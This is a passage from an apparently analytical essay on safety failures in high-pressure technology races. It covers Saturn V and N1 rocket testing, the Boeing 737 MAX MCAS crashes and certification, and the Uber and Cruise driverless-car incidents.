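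Wernher von Braun's team, which designed the Saturn V, had planned to test it one stage at a time, starting with launches that carried a working first stage and dummy upper stages. In late 1963 George Mueller, the new head of NASA's crewed programme, decided instead to fly all three stages and an Apollo spacecraft together on the first launch. Adding stages gradually would have used too many rockets and taken too long to meet Kennedy's deadline. Mueller also argued that engineers would learn little about the rocket they meant to use from launches with dummy stages. Several of von Braun's engineers thought Mueller's plan reckless, but von Braun later admitted that they could not have reached the Moon by 1969 without it.

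The first Saturn V flew without a crew on 9 November 1967 and worked almost perfectly. The flight was a first attempt at full scale, and the deadline had made it more ambitious.

The second flight, Apollo 6, on 4 April 1968, was much worse. The rocket shook lengthwise hard enough to have endangered a crew. Two of the five engines on the second stage stopped early, one of them only because crossed wires had sent it a signal meant for another engine. Later the third stage failed to restart.

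The engine failures came from a thin fuel pipe with a flexible section. On the ground, the pipe was so cold that air condensed on it, which damped its vibration. High above the Earth there was almost no air to condense, so the pipe shook until it broke. Engineers confirmed this by running liquid hydrogen through similar pipes in a vacuum chamber. NASA had fired these engines many times on the ground, but those firings did not test this pipe under flight conditions.

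At that point NASA faced much the same choice as Soviet officials had a year earlier. In January 1968 the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences had expected the third Saturn V to fly without a crew, but NASA put three astronauts on it. The lunar lander was late, and American intelligence suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send men around the Moon, so in August managers began planning to send this crew to the Moon.

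This was a serious gamble, partly motivated by rivalry, but NASA had better grounds for confidence than Mishin's bureau did. One of the Saturn V's two test flights had succeeded. Engineers had traced each fault in the other, reproduced the broken pipe, and ground-tested a fix for the shaking. Apollo 8 orbited the Moon at Christmas 1968. The Saturn V flew 13 times in all and reached orbit every time.

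### N1

The N1 was about as tall as Saturn V and had more thrust at lift-off, but its first stage needed 30 engines to produce that thrust. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, the engine designer, Nikolai Kuznetsov, had chosen an efficient but risky method of burning the fuel and limited each engine's thrust to about 150 tons.

The more engines a rocket has, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. If each has a 99 per cent chance of working, the chance that five engines all work is 95 per cent, but the chance that 30 all work is only 74 per cent. The N1 could fly with a few engines off. An automatic system called KORD monitored every engine, and when it detected a fault, it shut down that engine and the one opposite to keep the rocket balanced. KORD could not protect the rocket if one engine exploded and damaged the others.

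Kuznetsov's early engines used valves opened by small explosive charges, so the makers could not fire an engine and then fly it without rebuilding it. Instead they fired two engines from each batch of six and, if both worked, sent the other four to be fitted to the rocket. This method could let defective engines through. If one engine in ten has a hidden defect and the defects occur independently, both tested engines will be sound 81 per cent of the time, but a first stage with 30 untested engines will have three bad ones on average.

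Soviet engineers also never fired the complete first stage on the ground. They had test stands for the upper stages near Zagorsk, outside Moscow, but none big enough for the first stage's 30 engines. Leonid Voskresensky, a deputy to chief designer Sergei Korolev, wanted to build one. The two argued so bitterly that Korolev threatened to hit him with a stick. Voskresensky resigned in 1964.

Boris Chertok, another deputy, who worked on the KORD system, describes many other tests in his memoirs, *Rockets and People* (2011). He recalls that the main ring supporting the first stage broke in ten successive strength tests before it passed. Then workers found cracks under rivets, and bolts made of a new steel snapped. Fixing these problems took almost a year. The first rocket still flew without some of the strengthening and without its digital computer, which was too unreliable to use. The managers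 planned to run the rocket at reduced load.

The dates and times of the four launches, none of which carried a crew, come from RussianSpaceWeb's *The N1 Moon rocket*:

| Launch | When it failed | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | 69 seconds | Vibration broke two small pipes, and the leak caused a fire that led KORD to shut down every engine |
| 3 July 1969 | At lift-off | An engine's oxygen pump exploded, perhaps after swallowing a piece of metal, and the rocket fell back on its pad |
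| 27 June 1971 | 50 seconds | The exhaust from the engines created an unexpected twisting force, and the rocket spun out of control |
| 23 November 1972 | 107 seconds | A planned shutdown of the six central engines sent a surge of pressure through the fuel lines, or a pump exploded |

The first of these is the best documented. At ignition, the explosive charges produced a burst of electrical interference. KORD wrongly registered it as a pump spinning too fast and shut down a healthy engine and the one opposite it. The other 28 kept the rocket flying. Six seconds into the flight, vibration broke a tube carrying hot gas to a sensor, and 19 seconds later it broke one carrying fuel. The fuel and gas mixed and caught fire. The flames burned through the insulation on the cables, current leaked into KORD's wiring, and KORD shut down all the remaining engines almost at once.

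The second N1 launch destroyed one of the rocket's two launch pads less than two weeks before Apollo 11 took off for the Moon. The explosion was one of the largest in the history of rocketry and broke windows 40 kilometres away. Engineers argued over the causes of this failure and the fourth, partly because Kuznetsov's and Mishin's organisations each preferred explanations that blamed the other's work.

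The government cancelled the programme in May 1974, when a fifth rocket with improved engines was nearly ready. Engineers could test-fire each new engine before flying it. Decades later an American company bought some of the stored engines, and they powered four successful launches of its Antares rocket before one exploded in 2014. The N1 might therefore have worked eventually if its makers had had more attempts.

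### Why Saturn V worked and the N1 did not

The two rockets differed in ground testing. Both flew with working upper stages from the first launch, so Mueller's bold decision to do this does not set the Saturn V apart. Chertok blamed the first N1 failure on his colleagues' decision to save money by not building a test stand. He had a reason to favour this explanation, since his own system had shut down the engines, but the details support him. The electrical interference appeared at ignition and the first pipe broke after six seconds, so a full firing on a stand would very likely have exposed both problems.

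A test stand might also have revealed the pressure surge suspected in the fourth failure, if the engineers had rehearsed shutting down the central engines. It is less likely to have revealed the cause of the third, because the twisting force depended on how the exhaust flowed around a rocket in flight. The second failure probably came from a single bad pump or a stray piece of metal, and firing each engine before its flight could have caught the pump but not necessarily the metal. A stand would therefore have improved the N1's chances considerably, but it would not have guaranteed success, since NASA's ground firings had missed the faults that appeared on Apollo 6.

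The stand was missing largely because the Soviet programme lacked money. In 1967 NASA estimated that Apollo would cost about $23 billion, and at its peak the agency received more than 4 per cent of the federal budget. Korolev's bureau had to compete with nuclear missile programmes for money, factories and engineers. Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, told fellow officers in 1965 that the country could not afford flights to the Moon, and his ministry's rocket forces largely controlled the space budget.

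The Soviet government approved a Moon landing more than three years after Kennedy's speech, but the delay mattered less than those dates suggest because engineers had been working on the N1 since 1962, about as long as American engineers had been working on Saturn V. The N1 engineers lacked a settled purpose, however. They had designed the rocket to lift 75 tons into orbit and then had to raise that to 95 for a Moon landing, which made every weakness in the structure and engines harder to fix.

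Feuds between designers further drained the Soviet programme's scarce resources. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, had quarrelled with Korolev over fuels, and the two men eventually refused to sit in the same room. Korolev turned to Kuznetsov, who was new to rocket engines. Glushko joined a rival designer, Vladimir Chelomei, and in 1967 they won approval for a competing Moon rocket, which the government soon cancelled. Soviet planners also ran the flight around the Moon as a separate programme with its own rocket and spacecraft. Smithsonian magazine compares the Soviet system to a competitive market in which the losers refused to leave, whereas NASA could decide on one design and make its contractors follow it. NASA had also pursued several options in its early years, and the atomic bomb project had gained from pursuing several routes, but unlike the Soviet Moon programme,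 those projects had the resources to do so.

Korolev died during surgery in January 1966. His successor, Mishin, had less authority and was less skilled at handling ministers. A stronger leader might have won more money or stopped the Soyuz 1 flight. But Korolev himself had decided not to build a test stand, so his death does not explain the N1's worst weakness.

The race contributed to that decision, since a stand would have taken time as well as money. But even after the Americans reached the Moon, nobody built the stand for the last two launches. A lack of money and an inherited design explain those failures better than hurry does. The race persuaded Congress to pay for the tests, but it committed Soviet engineers to a goal that their government never fully funded.

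### The landing and its rehearsals

On 20 July 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin became the first people to land on the Moon. The landing depended on millions of parts and worked the first time, which is why Carlsmith and others use it as an example of people getting a complex thing right on the first try. But hardly any part of the journey was new by then.

The ten Gemini crews had practised meeting and docking in orbit. Robot landers called Surveyor had shown that the lunar surface would bear a spacecraft's weight. The lander flew without a crew in January 1968, and then four crewed missions each added a step:

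| Mission | What the crew tried |
|---|---|
| Apollo 7, October 1968 | The redesigned main spacecraft in Earth orbit, for 11 days |
| Apollo 8, December 1968 | The journey to the Moon, ten orbits around it and the return |
| Apollo 9, March 1969 | The lander in Earth orbit, including separation and docking |
| Apollo 10, May 1969 | The whole mission except the landing, down to about 15 kilometres above the surface |

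Apollo 11 was the sixth flight of Saturn V and the fourth of the lander. Only the final descent, touchdown, work on the surface and take-off from the Moon were first attempts. Astronauts had rehearsed even these on Earth, in simulators and jet-powered trainers. Armstrong had to eject from one of the trainers in May 1968, seconds before it crashed.

A rehearsal about two weeks before launch may have saved the landing. The instructors simulated a computer alarm that the controllers did not recognise, and the controllers called off the practice landing. The instructors told them afterwards that they should have carried on, and the controllers then wrote a list of every such alarm and what to do about it. During the real descent the overloaded computer gave a series of similar alarms, and within seconds a controller could tell the crew that it was safe to continue. Armstrong then found that the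 computer was taking them towards a field of boulders, so he flew past it by hand and landed with less than a minute's fuel left.

Neil Armstrong had put the chances of landing on Apollo 11 at about even, and the chances of coming home alive at about nine in ten. The attempt was not critical for the programme, though, because NASA had another rocket and crew that could have tried again in September, in time for Kennedy's deadline.

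Apollo still needed luck, even with rehearsals. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon because workers had unknowingly damaged it on the ground. The crew survived by using the lander as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 had made the same journey without a lander, so a similar explosion on the way out would have killed all three men aboard.

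## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2011 to 2020

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that had been in service for half a century, and Boeing had far more experience with passenger jets than de Havilland had when it built the Comet. Flying had also become very safe. In 2017, the year the MAX began carrying passengers, no airline had a fatal passenger jet crash. Then two MAXs crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software that few pilots had heard of pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings.

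The most detailed account of how Boeing came to build such an aircraft is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. It reads as a case against the company, but it draws on many of Boeing's own emails and records.

### A call from American Airlines

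In December 2010 Boeing's European rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to burn up to 15 per cent less fuel. The A320 competes directly with Boeing's 737. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told employees he didn't think the company would put new engines on the 737. He expected Boeing to build a completely new small airliner towards the end of the decade.

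American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years. That spring its chief executive called Boeing's to say that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 of the A320 family, half of them neos, and promised to buy 200 Boeing 737s. Half of the 737s were to have new engines, although Boeing had not yet formally decided to offer them. Boeing launched the re-engined 737 in August. One analyst put the cost of developing it at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

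Few cases in this report have such clear evidence that a rival led a company to change its design. Boeing reversed its plan within seven months, and the customer that forced the reversal had named the competitor.

Boeing also promised airlines that their 737 pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades this training from Level A, which can mean reading a bulletin, to Level E. Boeing made Level B, which involves computer lessons but no simulator, a design objective. In December 2011 it agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 on order and an option on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing $391 million.

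The promise gave Boeing a reason to avoid anything a regulator might consider new. In 2013 an engineer asked for a computerised check on the airspeed readings, like the one Boeing's 787 already had. Managers refused because of the cost and because the change might have led to simulator training.

### What MCAS did

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low on the ground, so the larger engines did not fit in the old position under the wings. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls.

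On the MAX, the engines tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. In a tight, fast turn that test pilots fly for certification, the control column also became easier to pull back when it should have kept resisting. FAA rules require a smooth response. Boeing tried fixing small metal vanes to the wings, which did not help enough, and then turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It worked as follows:

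1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack. The MAX had one on each side, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.
2. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.
3. The pilots could interrupt this with switches on the control column that also moved the stabiliser.
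4. About five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again if the reading was still too high.

MCAS normally stops when the nose comes down and the sensor reading drops, but if the sensor is stuck on a high reading, MCAS keeps moving the stabiliser. Suppose it moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots undo 2 degrees. After six rounds the stabiliser is 3 degrees out of place, and pulling on the column may no longer be enough to raise the nose. Pilots could use two switches to cut the electric power to the stabiliser, but they first had to recognise the problem.

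Boeing knew how to build a safer version of MCAS, because an earlier version on a US Air Force tanker compared readings from two sensors.

### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres only. Flight tests showed that the MAX also handled poorly close to a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 the programme's leaders approved extending MCAS to low speeds. Slower air exerts less force on the stabiliser, so the software had to move it further.

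| | First design | After March 2016 | After the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What activated MCAS | High angle of attack together with high g-force | High angle of attack | High angle of attack on both sensors |
| Largest movement each time | About 0.6 degrees | About 2.5 degrees, at low speed | Small enough for pilots to counter with the column |
| Repeated activation on one high reading | Possible | Possible | No |

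The first design needed two kinds of measurement to agree before it did anything. The redesign removed that protection and roughly quadrupled the movement.

Safety engineers rate a possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rules require more protection against the worse ones. The rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flying hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it. FAA guidance allows four seconds for this. But in a simulator in November 2012, before the redesign made MCAS stronger, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. At least six internal Boeing documents repeated the finding between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee found no sign that Boeing had told the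 FAA, and acknowledged that no rule required it to.

After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. It told the FAA this in December 2018, after the first crash, and admitted that it had never used a simulator to study the combined cockpit effects of failures that could trigger MCAS by mistake. Besides triggering MCAS, a bad angle-of-attack reading distorts the airspeed and altitude displays and sets off the stall warning, which shakes the control column. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had reacted so slowly.

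Some of his colleagues had noticed the problems. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think it was, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the plane badly out of trim, as happened to both crews that crashed.

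A second analysis would probably have shown that MCAS relied on one sensor. But engineers who still assumed pilots would react within four seconds could have rated the stronger version "major" again.

### How Boeing certified its own work

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work to authorised representatives, who are employees of the manufacturer but are supposed to act for the FAA while doing it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

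In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the Speed Trim System, which already adjusted the stabiliser on older 737s. One of the FAA's authorised representatives at Boeing agreed. The representative who raised concerns about false sensor readings in 2016 did not pass them on to the FAA either.

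On 30 March 2016, within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

A warning light might also have helped. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled the alert on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing found this out in August 2017 but did not tell the airlines and, with a representative's consent, put off the repair until 2020.

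Boeing denies hiding MCAS and says its employees repeatedly mentioned it to the FAA by name and described it as new. An international panel of regulators partly supports this. It found that the FAA had known something about MCAS, but that Boeing had given the information in fragments to separate groups of officials, none of whom could easily see its full significance. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. If they are right, a manufacturer could follow the rules without regulators knowing about a dangerous change.

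### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor to a MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and the check that should follow installation did not reveal the fault, according to Insurance Journal (2019). On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain wrote up several warnings but did not mention the stabiliser.

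The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and after 13 minutes the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019) explains in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the investigators treated Boeing as the catalyst but believed the crash would not have happened without the other factors. Five of the nine concerned the design of the aircraft or what Boeing had told pilots. The other four concerned the repair shop, the airline's maintenance, the incomplete log entry and the way the last crew handled the emergency. The mechanic had supplied photographs as proof of his work, but investigators found that they showed a different aircraft.

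Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it for most of the previous decade. This made it easy to blame the airline, although both pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s.

### Why the MAX kept flying

In November Boeing and the FAA each sent instructions for handling an unwanted nose-down movement. Neither mentioned MCAS, and FAA staff had deleted a reference to it from their draft. Boeing described the software to airlines a few days later, after they asked. At the end of the month DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* reported that Indonesia's preliminary findings pointed to equipment failures and weak safety measures at the airline. The investigators said they did not yet know whether the automatic system had contributed to the crash.

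In December the FAA estimated that without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software and said it lacked the data to justify grounding the plane.

The estimate of 15 crashes covered several decades, which makes the decision look less reckless. If airlines eventually flew 5,000 MAXs for 25 years each, that would be 15 crashes in 125,000 aircraft-years, or one in about 8,300. About 300 MAXs were in service during the little over four months between the two crashes, so they flew roughly 110 aircraft-years. On the FAA's estimate, the chance of another crash in that period was only about 1.3 per cent.

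The fleet's actual record was much worse than the officials' model implied. When the Lion Air aircraft crashed, the MAX had been in service for 17 months and the fleet had grown from nothing to about 250 aircraft, so it had accumulated fewer than 200 aircraft-years of service. At a rate of one crash per 200 aircraft-years, the chance of another within the next 110 aircraft-years would be more than 40 per cent. A single crash is weak evidence about a rate, but the gap between 40 per cent and the model's 1 per cent should have made officials doubt the model. The Comet had also returned to service between two crashes because experts trusted an analysis that was wrong.

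Commercial pressure continued. In January 2019 Boeing still argued that pilots needed only to read about MCAS. On 1 March the FAA replied that this might not be enough.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and the argument about pilots

On 10 March 2019 a MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and its left angle-of-attack sensor failed almost at once. MCAS activated four times. The pilots cut the power to the stabiliser, as Boeing had instructed, but they had left the engines at take-off thrust, and by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. They turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

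Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and the false sensor readings in their final report, published in December 2022. They attributed the sensor's failure to electrical faults present since the aircraft was new, and called Boeing's training inadequate. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS but disputed much of the rest. It thought an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. It also objected that the report included too little about the crew, who in its view could have recovered by controlling their speed and following the procedures. French investigators made similar criticisms.

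Both sides had some stake in the dispute, since the Ethiopian government owns the airline and the MAX is an American product. The evidence on thrust and speed suggests that the crew made mistakes. The first officer had only 207 hours on 737s, although the captain had more than 5,500. But the American board had itself warned in September 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots did not allow for several alarms going off at once. Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that designers shouldn't build in flaws and expect pilots to make up for them. That seems right, particularly as these pilots knew about the Lion Air crash and had instructions that Boeing considered sufficient, yet the plane still crashed.

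### Grounding and the courts

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. It let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 with the revised MCAS and required the simulator training that Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. Congress passed a law that year to tighten certification. The new requirements delayed the smallest version, the MAX 7, which first flew in 2018 and received its certificate only in August 2026 (Digital Journal, *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*, 2026).

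The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). In 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with defrauding the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS, but agreed not to pursue the charge if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance. In 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. Under President Trump, the Justice Department then dropped its demand for a guilty plea in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety.

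O'Connor said in 2023 that Boeing's crime might be the deadliest corporate crime in American history. He dismissed the case in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse, although he thought the deal failed to hold Boeing to account, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026. Prosecutors tried only one individual, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

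Civil claims have gone further. According to Lecourrier.vn's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026), a jury awarded $29 million in August 2026 to the family of Mick Ryan, an Irish engineer with the United Nations who died in the Ethiopian crash. Finn (2026) reports in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* that Ryan's widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the crash in open court.

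Delegating certification has remained a problem. Newsmax reports that in September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine against Boeing for violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials.

### Airbus was racing too

Competition alone probably did not cause the crashes. Airbus wanted the same customers and was also putting new engines on an old design, yet airlines had flown its A320neo for three years without a fatal crash by the time regulators grounded the MAX.

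Airbus could fit bigger engines more easily because it had designed the A320 in the 1980s with longer landing gear, which left more room under the wings. The A320's flight computers also compare three angle-of-attack sensors, but this does not guarantee safety. In 2014, two sensors on an older Airbus A321 froze at the same reading, and the computers rejected the third. This fault, which was not caused by a race, made the aircraft lose about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control.

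Airbus was also ahead. It launched the A320neo eight months before Boeing launched the MAX, and delivered it more than a year earlier. Boeing was trying to catch up using an airframe that was poorly suited to the new engines, and its managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 they cut 2,000 hours from one set of avionics tests to save money.

Boeing was not short of money, however. It spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, more than a hundred times the most it could have owed Southwest. Many current and former employees told the House Committee that the company had begun to put finance ahead of engineering after it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. On their account, Boeing's management chose what to sacrifice in response to pressure from Airbus.

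Boeing could have built a safer version of MCAS with existing knowledge and little extra hardware, since every MAX already had a second sensor. A few months' delay would have helped only if someone had used the time to ask what happened when one sensor failed, and the promise about simulator training discouraged people from asking. Rivalry is therefore strongly linked to the error in this case, through sales promises at least as much as through haste.

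Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably have built the new airliner that Albaugh described, which would not have needed MCAS. But a new design would have carried its own risks. Boeing's 787 was new in 2011, and regulators around the world grounded it in January 2013 after two battery failures. American investigators found flawed safety assumptions in that case too, and weak FAA oversight.

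## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Driverless-car technology is itself a form of AI, and several companies raced to offer driverless taxis. Google started first, in 2009, and its project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. The ride-hailing firm Uber set up a driverless unit in 2015, and General Motors bought the start-up Cruise the next year. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise taxi dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. Both companies later gave up developing driverless taxis, while Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities.

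### The crash in Tempe

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own sensors and software. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel and was supposed to take over if the software made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

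| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object, by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
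| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. A few seconds of past positions would have shown her walking steadily across the road. The designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators often encountered people doing so.

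The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator could act during the delay, but the car didn't alert her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

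By a rough calculation, the car would have hit her at about 18 mph if it had braked at the software's maximum, 7 metres per second squared, as soon as the software recognised the emergency. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The software's failure to predict her path therefore probably mattered more than the delay.

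Volvo's emergency braking might have saved her, but Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its brakes avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but a British research centre also tested the car on a track with a dummy, and the car stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

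Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The Board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor.

Uber's driverless unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the year before the crash. Research on automation had long shown that people are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and that they get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable.

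A colleague might have kept Vasquez's attention on the road. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave the operator a tablet for the notes and removed the second person, which let it test more cars. Cruise still used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

At least one Uber manager had complained days before Herzberg's death. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email from Robbie Miller, who ran the self-driving truck operations. Miller wrote that a car had been "damaged nearly every other day" in February. Uber's records list only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's. Miller may also have been counting minor damage and the operators' own mistakes.

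### Uber's attempt to catch up

Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, testified in February 2018 that he had hired a star engineer, Anthony Levandowski, from Waymo to help Uber catch up (BNN Bloomberg, *Kalanick takes the stand in Waymo trial*, 2018). Waymo had sued Uber for stealing its trade secrets, and its lawyers showed the court text messages between the two men. In one, Levandowski proposed to "take all the shortcuts we can find" (CBS News, *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*). The messages are weak evidence about the crash, because Kalanick had left the job nine months before it and the trial was about trade secrets, not road safety.

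According to 12News, documents obtained by the New York Times show that Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between operator interventions in Arizona, while Waymo's cars averaged about 5,600 miles in California. Cruise's cars averaged 1,250 miles between safety-related interventions in California, according to The Lowdown Blog (2018). The companies drove in different places and may have counted interventions differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 400-to-1 gap between Waymo and Uber. Despite these results, Uber's staff were under growing pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018 and to impress senior executives, according to Autofile (2018).

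The Board's findings don't mention competitors. The clearest link between haste and Herzberg's death is the decision to spread the operators over more cars. Without a rival, Uber's software might still have failed to recognise her. But the company fixed most of these faults within nine months of the crash. It changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay, kept the record of past positions and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation, the September 2018 software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. None of these changes needed a new discovery, so a company in less of a hurry could have made them before the crash, provided that someone there was responsible for asking for them.

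Like the Apollo 1 crew, Herzberg died in a test, but she had not agreed to take part. A driverless car encounters the full range of odd things people do only on real streets, so a fully representative test puts the public at risk. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission for such tests. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

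### Cruise in San Francisco

On 10 August 2023 California's utilities regulator allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides all over San Francisco, day and night. City officials had objected that stalled cars got in the way of fire crews. A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the request of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi braked but hit her too. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) recounts that it stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was designed to pull out of traffic. The woman survived with serious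 injuries.

Cruise's first statements left out the dragging and focused on the other driver, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive regulators, a finding Cruise emphasized. Staff had planned to play officials the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings a poor internet connection disrupted the video and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, according to the programmer Luu's notes on the lawyers' report. This explanation is barely plausible for one meeting, and less so for three. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report with federal safety regulators, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

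California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The company stopped its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money the business would still need.

Cruise was aiming for $1 billion in revenue in 2025 and preparing to start in one new city after another. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that insiders blamed a culture of putting speed ahead of safety, and that Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated its smaller rival Lyft. Still, nobody has shown that Cruise skipped a test that would have exposed this fault. Cars seldom hit someone whom another car has just knocked down, so a slower company might also have missed the problem. But with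 fewer taxis on the streets, it would have been less likely to discover the problem by injuring someone. Cruise's treatment of regulators is easier to connect with its wish to protect the expansion, because news that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian could stop it.

### Waymo's expansion and its crash record

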